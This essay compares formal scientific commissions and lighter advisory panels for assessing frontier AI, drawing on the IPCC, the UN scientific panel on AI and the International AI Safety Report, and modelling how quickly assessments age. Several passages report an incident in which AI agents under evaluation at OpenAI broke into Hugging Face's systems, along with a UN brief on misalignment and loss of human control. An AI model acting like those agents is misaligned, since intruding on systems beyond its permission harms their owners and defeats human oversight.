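# Formal scientific commissions and lighter advisory panels for advanced AI

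## The question and where it comes from

A scientific assessment is a report in which experts weigh existing research for people who have to make a decision. Governments already use such reports on climate change, biodiversity loss and the ozone layer. Since 2018 politicians and researchers have proposed similar reports for artificial intelligence, and more recently for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. They disagree about what kind of body should write the reports.

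One option is a formal commission, a permanent scientific body with an official mandate, appointed members and political standing. Many proposals take the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) as their model. Two UN organisations set up the IPCC in 1988, and it now has 195 member states. The other option is an advisory panel, a group of experts with few fixed procedures and little or no political standing of its own. Such a panel can start and change course quickly, but a government can also drop it quickly.

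### What an assessment body can and cannot do

Formal scientific commissions and lighter advisory panels guide the people who make rules but can't make rules themselves. People sometimes ask which kind of body should "govern" frontier AI, but neither would govern it in the ordinary sense of the word.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) is the best-known case. Its authors assess published literature and do no research of their own (IPCC, 2024). They use defined terms to show how certain each finding is. They may discuss what different responses would imply but do not tell policymakers which to choose.

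Two newer efforts on AI have adopted this restraint. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), or UN Panel, describes its mandate as scientific and non-political. Its founding text, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), calls for one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" report a year. The International AI Safety Report (the Safety Report) began at the Bletchley Park summit of November 2023, under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. According to the UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023), the Safety Report's writers were to summarise existing research and make no policy or regulatory recommendations.

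Advice goes further than assessment, because an adviser says what to do. An early Canadian-French plan for an International Panel on AI was closer to advice. Under the mandate that the Prime Minister of Canada published, the panel would carry out analysis "in order to guide AI policy development" and write reports at its members' request. The term "advisory panel" can be misleading, because in this debate it means a group with a lighter setup, which may assess without recommending anything.

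Regulators, standards bodies and inspectorates do different work from scientific commissions and advisory panels. *International AI Institutions*, a literature review of 49 proposals for new AI bodies, sorts them into seven models and separates scientific consensus-building from norm-setting, regulation and enforcement.

The review counts informal groups of states such as the G7 as institutions, alongside treaty bodies and full international organisations. A regulator issues rules that others must follow. A standards body, such as the International Organization for Standardization, writes specifications that firms and states may adopt. An inspectorate checks what people actually do, and the usual example is the safeguards department of the International Atomic Energy Agency.

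An assessment body has none of these powers. The UN Panel reported in July 2026 that the companies under evaluation largely design the safety tests themselves, and that government experts mostly receive the data that developers choose to share. The General Assembly gave the panel no power to demand the rest. Sunak (2023), then British prime minister, also kept assessment separate from testing in *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* at Bletchley Park, announcing an expert panel to report on the science and government institutes to test new models before release.

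Findings therefore affect rules only through people who read them and then negotiate. IPCC assessments underlie the talks under the UN climate convention. For AI, the UN Panel presents its report at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting of up to two days. Diplomats argued at length about what that meeting should lead to. CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue* (2025) traces the drafts. One draft proposed a General Assembly resolution on AI governance, and a later one proposed a negotiated declaration. The final text provides only for consultations on "common understandings".

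Even for climate, separating informing policy from prescribing it took some work. In the IPCC's first round, from 1988 to 1990, one of its working groups debated policy options. Several developing countries distrusted a forum in which participants from richer countries outnumbered theirs. In 1990 the negotiations moved to a separate committee, which drafted the climate convention.

### The paper behind the question

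The suggestion that lighter panels might suit AI better comes from *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, which Lewis Ho and colleagues published in July 2023. *Exploring institutions for global AI governance* (Ho, 2023), a summary on Google DeepMind's website, lists collaborators from six universities and from OpenAI. People at companies that such a body would have to assess therefore helped write the proposal, though this does not settle whether the reasoning is good.

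Ho and colleagues asked which jobs in AI governance need to be done internationally and grouped them under four possible institutions. One would set standards and perhaps monitor compliance, one would spread access to advanced AI, and one would do technical safety research. The fourth, a Commission on Frontier AI, would bring experts together to write thorough assessments of questions such as how regulation affects innovation, who receives the benefits of AI, and which capabilities could be used for both peaceful and harmful purposes.

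Experts differed widely in 2023 about what advanced AI would bring, and still do on many points. Ho and colleagues start their case for the commission from this disagreement. They feared that it might widen as the effects of AI grew, and that states would then find it harder to act together. They also thought that some risks call for international action before any harm has occurred, which is difficult without a widely accepted account of where the technology is heading.

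They then named two main obstacles. The scientific obstacle was that future capabilities are hard to predict and researchers had published relatively little on the risks of advanced AI. For comparison, they noted that a recent IPCC assessment had 234 authors from 66 countries and drew on 14,000 papers. A commission might have to hold workshops and publish research agendas to stimulate the research it was meant to summarise.

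The political obstacle is that governments have economic and strategic reasons to prefer some findings over others. Ho and colleagues wanted a clear buffer between experts and policymakers. They doubted that the IPCC's arrangement would provide one for AI, since states would nominate the experts and AI lacked a discipline as mature as climate science to hold political interests in check. Broad representation makes a commission more legitimate, but they warned that it might also make agreement harder.

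They consider the commission's aim worthwhile in most circumstances, but think a commission, particularly one with broad political representation, may fail to build scientific consensus. They suggest that the pace of change may therefore call for nimbler responses, such as scientific advisory panels that are less institutionalised and have less political authority.

### The argument in six premises

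That last suggestion is very short, and a reader has to supply several steps to turn it into an argument for lighter panels. Set out in full, it runs like this:

1. Policy on advanced AI gains from a shared expert finding.
2. AI changes faster than a formal body can assess it.
3. The science is thin and disputed, so agreement is hard.
4. Political representation invites politicisation, meaning that people shape or reject a scientific finding for political reasons.
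5. Lighter panels suffer less from the speed of change, the thin science and the politics.
6. What lighter panels lose in authority matters less than what they gain.

If all six hold, governments should prefer lighter panels, at least while AI keeps moving at its present speed.

Ho and colleagues state the premise about shared findings modestly, saying that consensus could help states to act and that seeking it could be a promising first step. Pouget, Dennis and colleagues make a stronger claim in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*. Drawing on the experience with climate change, they call a shared, science-based picture an important first step toward collective action. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Mustafa Suleyman, a founder of DeepMind, went further before the Bletchley Park summit. They called an independent scientific consensus "essential"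 to developing safe AI, according to Global Relay's *Global debate on AI regulation gathers pace with call for international panel*. Most of the support for the premise is an analogy with climate change, where governments have been slow to act on agreed science.

Ho and colleagues state only part of the premise about speed. They call the pace of change extraordinary, but they do not estimate how long a commission would need to write a report or how soon the report would go out of date. They worry about slowness mostly in the standard-setting organisation, which they suggest might team up with faster expert bodies. A formal body also may not have to be slow. An earlier proposal by Kemp and others, which *International AI Institutions* describes, would have had a single panel write a full assessment every three years and quick reports on special issues as they came up.

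Three years later, the UN Panel agreed with the factual part of this premise, writing that AI development "is outpacing prior expert assessments and regulatory cycles". It also described an evidence dilemma, in which policymakers need evidence to act but may get it too late. But it treated the speed of change as a reason for a standing body that keeps revising its work. The speed of change can therefore support either side, depending on how fast a formal body can work.

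Ho and colleagues argue most firmly that the science is thin, and they had good grounds in 2023. Critics cited in *International AI Institutions* give two more reasons. Roberts points out that almost two decades of multilateral scientific assessments came before the IPCC. Bak-Coleman and others note that researchers who study digital technologies often cannot get the data. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025), which proposes giving the consensus-building role to a leading AI research conference, adds from inside the field that there was little demand for consensus because little of practical importance used to depend on whether AI researchers agreed.

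Ho and colleagues tentatively describe a political trade-off, and the worry has persisted. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) liked the idea of an IPCC-style structure for AI, but they thought the IPCC's consensus procedure had exposed it to pressure from governments that preferred low estimates of risk. They expected similar pressure over AI from geopolitical rivalry and from the companies that build the systems.

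None of this yet shows that a lighter panel would do better than a commission, even if a commission would struggle. That comparison rests entirely on premises 5 and 6, and Ho and colleagues argue for neither. They mention lighter panels as an example of a nimble response, without describing one or pointing to one that has worked, and they connect the idea only to the pace of change.

A small panel would be faster, but its advantage is much less clear when there is little research, because its members would read the same few papers as everyone else. They might agree sooner, but possibly because whoever chose them left out the people who disagree.

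The political advantage is also uncertain. A panel without seats for governments gives diplomats less to argue about, but it depends on the goodwill of whoever convened it. According to Global Relay, Wendy Hall, a computer scientist at the University of Southampton, told a House of Lords committee in 2023 that two British advisory bodies, the AI Council and the advisory board of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, no longer existed.

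Ho and colleagues never weigh the loss of authority against the gains. In a footnote, though, they write that if legitimacy is the main concern, a commission might adopt the IPCC's line-by-line approval. Under that procedure, government delegates must agree to each sentence of a summary, which would give governments a very direct say in the text.

The first premise and the last are also in tension. If the benefit comes from a finding that governments share, a panel with little standing could produce a quick and accurate report that no government feels bound to take seriously. A similar trade-off appears in work on technical standards. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) rates a standards track limited to the governments that signed the Seoul Declaration, a 2024 summit statement on AI, as high on responsiveness and expertise but low on legitimacy.

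It would be unfair to attribute the full six-step argument to Ho and colleagues, who only express a doubt about formal commissions and briefly point toward an alternative. They hedge throughout, and in their conclusion they return to the commission, call its task challenging, and do not mention lighter panels again. Ho's summary mentions the scientific difficulty but omits the politicisation and the panels. Governments have since built several of the bodies that were hypothetical when Ho and colleagues wrote, so it is now possible to check the premises against experience.

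### Main events, 2018 to 2026

- **June and December 2018.** Canada and France call for an international study group on AI in the Government of Canada's *Canada-France Statement on Artificial Intelligence* (2018), dated 7 June. In December they announce a mandate for an International Panel on AI, modelled on the IPCC according to the United Nations University's *Why We Need an Intergovernmental Panel for Artificial Intelligence*. The plan later turns into the Global Partnership on AI.
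- **2 November 2023.** The countries at Bletchley Park agree to support the Safety Report. Sunak says that the way the IPCC was set up inspired the idea, and that shared understanding must keep pace with AI.
- **22 September 2024.** The UN General Assembly adopts the Global Digital Compact, in which states commit themselves to a scientific panel on AI "with balanced geographic representation", in the wording that ITU's *Objective 5. Enhance international governance of artificial intelligence* reproduces.
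- **26 August 2025.** After months of negotiation the UN General Assembly establishes the UN Panel, with 40 members on three-year terms and a remit that excludes military AI.
- **July 2026.** The UN Panel publishes its first report, a preliminary one, a week before the first Global Dialogue in Geneva. At the launch, in remarks that the United Nations (2026) published, Secretary-General António Guterres recalls an earlier summit's question about whether international cooperation could keep up with technology. "Today offers one answer," he says.

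## What makes a scientific body formal or light

A scientific body's formality depends on its legal basis, the appointment of its members, the approval of its text, its permanence and funding, and whether anyone must make a decision after it reports. Among existing bodies, institutionalisation and political authority often do not go together, although Ho and colleagues described lighter panels as having less of both. The UN General Assembly created the UN Panel by resolution and appointed its members, but no government approves what the panel publishes. Nominees of about thirty governments read drafts of the Safety Report before publication, even though it rests on no treaty or UN resolution. It is therefore hard to say which of the two is more formal.

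### Five properties

A body's legal basis is the act that created it. The easiest way to judge its strength is to ask who would have to act to abolish the body. For the UN Panel, that is the General Assembly. The EU scientific panel, which advises on enforcing the EU's AI Act, has its basis in the Act itself, so legislators would have to change the law. A group convened by one official has a much weaker basis. The UN Secretary-General's High-Level Advisory Body on AI, for example, started in 2023 and finished in 2024, and the United Nations' *FAQ* on the UN Panel describes it as a temporary expert group.

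Appointment concerns who makes the final decision on membership. Governments may nominate people without choosing them, and a committee may draw up a list that someone else has to confirm, so the test is who can reject a nominee. It also matters whether members represent their governments or speak for themselves. Some bodies have both kinds of member, with government delegates and scientists meeting separately.

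Whoever can stop or change a sentence before publication has the power of approval over the text. A government that can only comment lacks this power, because the authors can reject its comments. Approval rules also vary in strictness. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed an Advisory Council that could amend the wording of the UN Panel's reports by a two-thirds vote on each amendment. The council would also approve the final report, by consensus if possible and by two-thirds if not. No single member could then have blocked a report, whereas one delegation can when everyone has to agree.

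A body is permanent if it continues without anyone having to renew it. Its funding is secure if it does not have to keep asking for its budget. The two usually go together, but a body can have a long mandate and very little money, or be well funded by its host without a long-term mandate.

A duty to respond exists when some decision must follow a report. One test is whether anyone would break a rule if governments ignored the report completely. A place on a meeting's agenda does not pass this test, since delegates can hear the report without acting on it. The EU scientific panel comes closer than most because it can formally alert the AI Office, the European Commission's unit for general-purpose AI, to a systemic risk (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, 2026).

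### The IPCC, IPBES and UNSCEAR

The IPCC is an organisation of governments that scientists write for. Any member country of the UN or the World Meteorological Organization can join, and a plenary of those countries takes all major decisions, according to the IPCC's *Principles and Procedures*. Governments also control the rules: they adopted the procedures for preparing reports in 1999, and the version published in 2013 lists amendments at seven later sessions (IPCC, 2013). Other written rules cover finances, elections to the IPCC's leading body (the Bureau), what literature authors may use, and handling possible errors in finished assessments.

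An IPCC report starts with an outline, which governments approve. According to *Governmental Approval*, a study of the procedure, the outline leaves authors a good deal of freedom in how they treat each topic, and they work autonomously until governments comment on the second draft. The IPCC's *Procedures for the Preparation, Review, Acceptance, Adoption, Approval, and Publication* sets out three stages of review. Experts review the draft first, normally for eight weeks. Experts and governments then review it together, and finally governments review the summary for policymakers.

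That summary needs line-by-line approval, but the much longer scientific report underneath it does not. Governments therefore have most control over the outline and the summary, while scientists control most of the work in between. According to Pouget and colleagues, the whole cycle takes five to seven years and requires significant investment and expertise from participating states.

The Intergovernmental Science-Policy Platform on Biodiversity and Ecosystem Services (IPBES) has a similar structure. Its member states help settle the objectives, scope and outline of each assessment, and they approve the summary, though Pouget and colleagues describe the scrutiny as typically less detailed than the IPCC's. Its working methods are more flexible. IPBES forms and dissolves working groups as needed, while the IPCC keeps fixed ones, and IPBES authors can use indigenous and local knowledge as well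 as government and nonprofit reports that have not been peer reviewed. This flexibility made its work less consistent and less relevant to policy, and a 2019 review concluded that IPBES needed to do more to feed its work into policy. Flexible methods do not make IPBES a light body, because governments still appoint its leadership, set its rules and approve its summaries.

Governments have a smaller role in the United Nations Scientific Committee on the Effects of Atomic Radiation (UNSCEAR). The General Assembly appoints a committee of scientists, which studies the levels and effects of exposure to ionising radiation with the help of a secretariat. Governments supply data, commission reports and review drafts, but they do not approve the reports. UNSCEAR reports directly to the General Assembly, which passes resolutions acknowledging its reports. Pouget and colleagues think these resolutions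 reinforce the reports' legitimacy.

In 2024 Pouget and colleagues advised the UN against copying UNSCEAR's arrangement for AI. They argued that UNSCEAR works in a fairly stable field and does not deal with safety standards or the economic benefits of the technology. Only 31 countries have seats on its scientific committee. AI changes quickly, and states have large economic and security interests in it. Pouget and colleagues preferred a body like the IPCC, in which scientists and policymakers write the report together, because reaching agreement has political value in itself. The General Assembly did not follow this advice a year later, and the UN Panel now looks more like UNSCEAR than like the IPCC.

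### The rules of the Safety Report

The UK government, which commissioned the Safety Report, set procedures for the interim and full versions of the first report in its *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024). Under these procedures, the chair makes the final decision on the scope, on who joins the writing group, and on the content, including the wording of the final version. The chair also appoints a group of senior advisers.

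Governments take part through an Expert Advisory Panel. Each country invited to Bletchley Park could nominate one member, and the UN, the EU and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) also have nominees. The panel should meet at least twice while each report is being prepared and give feedback on drafts. The chair tries to bring members to a consensus and decides if they cannot agree. A member who still disagrees can have the objection printed in a footnote or an appendix. Ireland's nominee did so in the interim report of May 2024, with a brief note of concern that the report's general tone was too negative.

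The nominees listed for the first full report in *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) include university researchers from Brazil and Chile, as well as people from the US Department of Commerce and the Ministry of Cabinet Affairs of the United Arab Emirates. A comment from the advisory panel may therefore be close to a government's position or have little to do with it.

Accounts differ slightly on who controls the text and who made the rules, but in none of them can a government overrule the writers. The 2024 procedures give the final decision to the chair alone. Bengio wrote that the experts, led by the chair, "collectively had full discretion" over the content, and *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Ravindran and colleagues, 2026) says the same of the second report. Pouget and colleagues say that the UK government set the procedures on its own, while the UK government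 (2025) says that the chair and the advisory panel agreed on them.

The arrangement's future is undecided. The UK government promised to provide the secretariat until the participating countries agree on a suitable long-term international home, and in early 2025 it confirmed Bengio as chair only for 2025. The report has still been well supported. Pouget and colleagues call the expertise of the secretariat at the UK's AI Safety Institute a significant advantage that the UN would find difficult to reproduce.

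### Resolution 79/325

Costa Rica and Spain led the negotiations on the UN Panel. The Global Observatory's *Four Ways the International Scientific Panel on AI Should Approach AI Risk* calls the negotiations arduous. They produced resolution A/RES/79/325, which is four pages long. Only three of its twelve numbered paragraphs deal with the panel alone, and the rest concern the Global Dialogue or both.

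The UN General Assembly specified that the 40 members serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. It asked the Secretary-General to hold an open call with published criteria and recommend 40 people for the Assembly to appoint. The criteria were expertise in AI and related fields, an interdisciplinary perspective, and a balance of regions and of men and women. States could nominate candidates, and the Secretary-General had to give their nominations "due consideration". Individuals could also apply, and more than 2,600 people from over 140 countries did.

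No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation, and UN employees cannot serve. China, Germany and the United States each have two members, and no other country has more than one. Candidates had to disclose financial, professional and personal interests that might affect their impartiality, and members must keep their disclosures up to date. The members elect two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country. In March 2026 they chose Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner.

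The Assembly appointed the members in February 2026, in a recorded vote that the United States had requested, according to Business Standard's *New AI panel to give insights on opportunities, risks and impacts* (2026). States had the most direct control over the panel at this vote, since they could have refused the list. The members then became UN "experts on mission". According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, each has promised under that status not to seek or accept instructions from any government or other source.

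Some states hoped that the panel's annual report would recommend policies, although its mandate is non-prescriptive. At a briefing in June 2026, the Group of 77 and China, a bloc of developing countries, asked whether the first report would contain concrete and actionable recommendations. Bengio replied that the panel makes no recommendations and would very quickly become politicised if it did, according to UN Transcripts' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026). The co-chairs can brief the Assembly up to twice a year. Delegates can express views at these briefings, but the resolution gives them no right to see or change a draft.

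The mandate also limits the panel to analysing existing research, which may constrain the members if they want to compare risks between countries. The Global Observatory suggests that they would then need an outside observatory to collect the data, or governments to report on themselves.

Alongside the annual report, the panel may publish thematic briefs "as it deems necessary", so it needs nobody's permission to take up a new subject. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) announced the first brief in September. The brief dealt with an incident in which AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. The members have also been somewhat flexible about the annual schedule. The United Nations had promised the first annual report for July 2026, but the members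 called the July document preliminary, and Bengio told the Assembly to expect the first annual report in 2027.

The resolution excludes military AI only in its preamble, but the members treat the limit as binding. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI also places malicious use of chemical and biological technologies outside its mandate where it concerns the military domain. The boundary is awkward for frontier AI because soldiers and civilians can use the same general-purpose model.

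The Assembly provided no new budget. It asked the Secretary-General to arrange support "within existing resources and mandates", drawing on staff from across the UN, and it encouraged voluntary contributions, provided they are public. Germany, Japan, Spain and the private Omidyar Network Fund gave money or in-kind help for the first report. The panel's secretariat writes that the panel could not have done its work without them. Nine rapporteurs came from other UN bodies, and three people from the United Nations University helped with editing and drafting. At the June briefing, Bengio asked delegates to help pay for more in-person meetings.

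Under the resolution's final paragraph, the Assembly "may" consider and decide on the continuation of the panel's terms of reference at its eighty-second session, during a review of the Global Digital Compact that the UN plans for 2027. The resolution has no expiry date, so on the plainest reading the panel continues if the Assembly does nothing. But the members' terms end on 11 February 2029, according to IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI*, and someone will have to appoint their successors. The United Nations calls the panel a standing mechanism, which fairly describes the intention, though states will have at least two chances to reconsider before the decade ends.

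### The rules that the UN Panel had to write

The resolution does not explain how the panel should arrive at its rules of procedure, a large gap that Tony Oweke of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, pointed out in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (June 2026). Oweke, who had represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in the UN's negotiations on AI, writes that governments could not agree on detailed principles for the panel and settled for a vague text. At the IPCC and IPBES, the plenary of member states decides the rules on conflicts of interest, the preparation and approval of reports, and the role of experts. At the UN Panel, according to Oweke, the co-chairs and up to three vice-chairs must both write and apply these rules.

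The panel had little time to establish its working methods. At the first meeting in March 2026, Guterres told members that they would do so and deliver an assessment within a few months (*Amid Rising Global Tensions, Secretary-General Urges Trusted Scientific Guidance on Artificial Intelligence*). In June, less than two weeks before the report was due, the EU was still asking how the panel managed conflicts of interest and settled scientific disagreements.

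Bengio outlined the rules at the briefing. The members divided themselves into seven working groups by subject and opened every group's drafts and meetings to all 40 members. Each group had a volunteer facilitator, who kept it on schedule but had no extra say. After a meeting in Madrid in April, they added a small editorial group, with at least one volunteer from each working group, to handle urgent decisions about the text. Each member could then read the whole report and sign off or refuse. A refusal would have been recorded at the end of the report without stopping publication, but nobody refused. The published text represents a "broad consensus", and no member has to endorse every point.

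Because governments left the rules open, the UN Panel's members could keep control of the text. But the rules they set are less secure than the IPCC's. Only a plenary of governments can change an IPCC procedure, whereas the Panel's next members could presumably drop the sign-off or the editorial group on their own.

### Five bodies compared

The table applies the five properties to each body.

| Body | Legal basis | Who appoints | Who approves the text | Permanence and funding | Must a decision follow? |
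|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPCC | Two UN organisations founded it in 1988 | States nominate experts and elect the Bureau | 195 governments, line by line (summary only) | Permanent, in cycles of five to seven years; relies on investment by states | No |
| IPBES | Intergovernmental platform with a plenary of member states | Governments appoint the leadership | Member states, usually in less detail (summary only) | Permanent, with temporary working groups | No |
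| UNSCEAR | UN committee that reports to the General Assembly | General Assembly | The committee; states only comment | Permanent, with a secretariat | No, but the Assembly acknowledges reports by resolution |
| UN Panel | General Assembly resolution | General Assembly, from the Secretary-General's list | The 40 members | No expiry date, but a possible review in 2027; existing UN resources and donations | No, but the panel presents its report at the Global Dialogue |
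| Safety Report | Summit agreement and a UK commission | The chair picks the writers; governments nominate advisers | The chair; nominees only advise | No permanent home; the UK provides the secretariat | No |

The last column hardly varies because none of these bodies can oblige a government to act. At most, a formal body is guaranteed a hearing, as UNSCEAR is in the General Assembly. The Safety Report has only summits and its advisory panel, whose members are supposed to promote the findings in their own countries, according to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* page on the panel.

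The UN Panel is formal in its legal basis and in how its members are appointed. Its process for approving text is lighter than the IPCC's, and arguably lighter than the Safety Report's, because no group of government nominees comments on its drafts. Its funding doesn't look much more secure than the Safety Report's. Bengio's authority depends heavily on each body's rules. Under the 2024 procedures, he could decide the Safety Report's wording even if every government nominee objected. On the UN Panel, which is more official, he is one of two co-chairs among 40 members and has no veto.

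Ho and colleagues' contrast between a commission and lighter panels therefore combines several separate choices. Their worry about politicisation concerns who nominates the experts and who approves the text. A lighter panel has less authority largely because of its legal basis and how its members are appointed. Governments that dislike line-by-line approval can drop it and keep a UN mandate, as the Assembly did, or replace it with a two-thirds vote, as the Oxford proposal would have done.

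Some combinations of properties may work badly. Oweke warns that too much government involvement can damage a body's scientific credibility, but that complete isolation from governments can make its findings irrelevant to them. If Pouget and colleagues are right that governments come to accept findings partly by helping to write them, the UN Panel lost a way to gain their acceptance when it kept them away from the text. Because the choice is among combinations of properties, the labels "formal" and "light" are uninformative unless a proposal also specifies who appoints the members, who can change the text and who pays.

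## Whether a formal body can keep up with AI

The claim that AI changes faster than a formal body can assess it rests on three delays. Governments need time to negotiate the body's mandate and choose its members. The members then need time to write their report, including some time after the evidence cut-off, when they stop considering new research. The published report then ages until the next one replaces it.

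The founding delay occurs only once for each body, while the time spent writing a report and the time it has to last affect every report. Founding is slow when diplomats disagree, and writing is slow when many people have to review or approve the text. How long a report has to last depends mostly on the body's mandate and budget. A body can therefore be very slow to set up and quite quick afterwards, as the UN Panel was.

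### How old the evidence is when people read it

Suppose a commission publishes a report every T months, each one d months after its evidence cut-off. The newest evidence in a report is d months old at publication and d + T months old just before the next report. If people consult the report at a steady rate in between, that evidence is on average d + T/2 months old when they read it.

Whether nine months, say, is a long time depends on how fast the technology changes. One common measure comes from METR, a research group that tests AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own). METR rates each software task by how long a human expert would take to finish it, then estimates how long a task the best agents can complete. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reported in July 2026 that this length had been doubling every four to seven months. Its chart shows a doubling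 time of 6.6 months at first and 4.6 months since October 2024.

Dividing the average age of the evidence by the doubling time shows how many times the task length has doubled since the cut-off.

| Schedule | d | T | Average age | Doublings since the cut-off | Growth in task length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six-year cycle | 12 months | 72 months | 48 months | 7 to 12 | about 120 to 4,100 times |
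| Annual report | 3 months | 12 months | 9 months | 1.3 to 2.3 | 2.4 to 4.8 times |
| Four-monthly update | 1 month | 4 months | 3 months | 0.4 to 0.8 | 1.3 to 1.7 times |

The values of d and T are assumptions. Six years is roughly the length of an IPCC cycle, and the example assumes the body publishes nothing in between. The top row is also a poor forecast, because a trend that has lasted a few years may not last another four. But the rows differ so much that the exact assumptions hardly matter. If an annual report took six months to write after the cut-off instead of three, the average age would be twelve months, still only a quarter of the age under a six-year cycle.

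Publishing more often helps more than writing faster. In the six-year example, the evidence is 48 months old on average, and the wait between reports accounts for 36 of those months. Halving the writing time would save six months, while halving the interval would save eighteen. A commission with enough people to work on several reports at once could keep a slow, careful review and still be much more current than the IPCC's schedule suggests. Kemp and others proposed full assessments every three years. With six months of writing after the cut-off, the evidence in these would be two years old on average, or about three and a half to six doublings behind, which is a good reason for the quick special reports they also wanted.

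Task length doesn't measure most of what policymakers want to know. METR's tasks come from software engineering and related research, and the results don't show whether safeguards work or who loses a job. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, by Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, points out that the figures also describe tasks that systems complete with 50% reliability. Few employers would consider that reliable enough to leave an agent unsupervised.

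The formula also makes the evidence look more recent than it is, because it counts only from the cut-off. Researchers need time to run and publish a study, and companies have often released better models by the time it appears. The UN Panel faced this problem with a test of AI research engineering, in which agents beat human researchers at tasks of up to two hours but did worse at eight-hour tasks. Its members warned that readers should treat the results as "a floor, not a ceiling" because models had improved since they were published.

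### How long the UN Panel took

A little over 21 months passed between the Global Digital Compact of September 2024 and the UN Panel's first report on 1 July 2026. Diplomats took the first eleven months to agree on the founding resolution. The General Assembly took another five and a half months to appoint the members, in February 2026, and they first met on 3 March, according to Oweke. More than 17 of the 21 months had therefore passed before the members could work together, which is about two and a half to four doublings by METR's measure.

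The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI then moved quickly. It says its members worked on the report for three months after their first meeting, holding one three-day plenary in person and over 60 virtual meetings, or between four and five a week. The report is almost 60 pages long and has 386 numbered references. No government had to approve it, so the members could publish it less than four months after they first met.

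The lighter Safety Report took six months from its commission at Bletchley Park to the interim version of May 2024. Once the UN Panel existed, it wrote its first report in less time, but its task was somewhat easier. By 2026 its members, including Bengio, could draw on two full editions of the Safety Report, and they cite the second one several times. Their report was also only preliminary.

The lighter body took six months to go from the political decision to its first publication. The UN Panel took 21 months, or about ten if counted from its founding resolution. On either count, a government that wants an answer this year shouldn't wait for a new commission to be set up.

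This advantage is largest for the first report. The UN Panel won't have to repeat the negotiations of 2024 and 2025 before its next report. A light panel takes less time to set up, but it may have to be set up repeatedly because a convener can let it lapse.

The UN Panel has also shown that it can respond to events. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems, according to Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'*. The panel published its brief on the incident on 21 September, seven to twelve weeks later. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, the members used disclosures by both companies, wider research and an independent investigation by METR. A lighter panel probably could not have been much faster unless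 it had investigated the incident itself.

Readers will mostly have to wait for the next annual report for anything the briefs don't cover. That report is meant to inform the second Global Dialogue in New York in May 2027, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* page, so the first interval between reports is about ten months. The members also said they would update the July report progressively during the year, but the September brief covers only a small part of it.

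### The Safety Report's timetable

The Safety Report began as an annual publication, and its first full edition came out in January 2025. By October its writers had concluded that one report a year could not keep up with the field. Bengio and colleagues explained this in an opinion piece on the day they published the first of two shorter Key Updates.

The International AI Safety Report's *First key update* (2025) came out on 15 October and covered new capabilities and their implications for risk. The International AI Safety Report's *Second key update* (2025), on technical safeguards and risk management, followed on 25 November. The second full edition, the International AI Safety Report (2026), came out on 3 February 2026, in time for a summit in India, and credits over 100 experts with writing it. It is 220 pages long, according to Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio*, an interview with the chair.

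In the year after the first full edition, the team published three more texts. That average of one every four months matches the schedule in the table, but the gaps were uneven, at eight and a half months, six weeks and ten weeks. On a random day that year, the latest text was on average 3.3 months old, not counting the time between cut-off and publication. It would have been two months old on average if the texts had been evenly spaced, and six with only an annual report.

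Each Key Update also covered only part of the subject. A regulator who cared mainly about safeguards got nothing new for almost ten months after January 2025, then got two texts within ten weeks. Summit dates may explain some of this bunching, since the full editions came out shortly before the summits in Paris and India. Publishing just before ministers meet gives a team a better chance of an audience, but its schedule then follows the diplomatic calendar more than the technology.

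The UN Panel and the Safety Report have ended up with similar schedules, although only the Panel is backed by a General Assembly resolution. Both publish a long report about once a year and shorter texts on narrower subjects. The premise that formal bodies are too slow therefore holds for founding a body and for any commission that copies the IPCC's cycle, but not for formal bodies in general. The UN Panel wrote quickly despite its official mandate and appointed members. Government approval of the text probably would have slowed it down, but the General Assembly did not ask for that.

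### Findings that events overtook

Some findings go out of date quickly, even on a fast reporting schedule. Test scores are the easiest to track. The table combines figures from Bengio and colleagues (October 2025) and the UN Panel's report (July 2026). Humanity's Last Exam is a set of very hard questions from many fields, FrontierMath consists of problems that take mathematicians hours or days, and GPQA Diamond tests science at PhD level.

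| Best score on | Around the start of 2025 | October 2025 | Mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | about 5% | about 25% | 45% |
| FrontierMath | about 10% | about 25% | 88% |
| GPQA Diamond | about 75% | 85% | about 95% |

The two series do not match exactly. The UN Panel puts the best FrontierMath score in January 2025 at 19%, while Bengio and colleagues put it at about 10%. Even so, someone who relied on the October update in the summer of 2026 would have believed that AI solved a quarter of these problems when it solved almost nine in ten. The October update was meant to keep policymakers current, but it was about nine months old by then.

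Bengio and colleagues also changed their judgement of what was important. They recall that in January 2025, reasoning models (which work through a problem in steps before answering) were a recent development with uncertain implications. By October they described the same models as "background infrastructure" that millions of people used every day.

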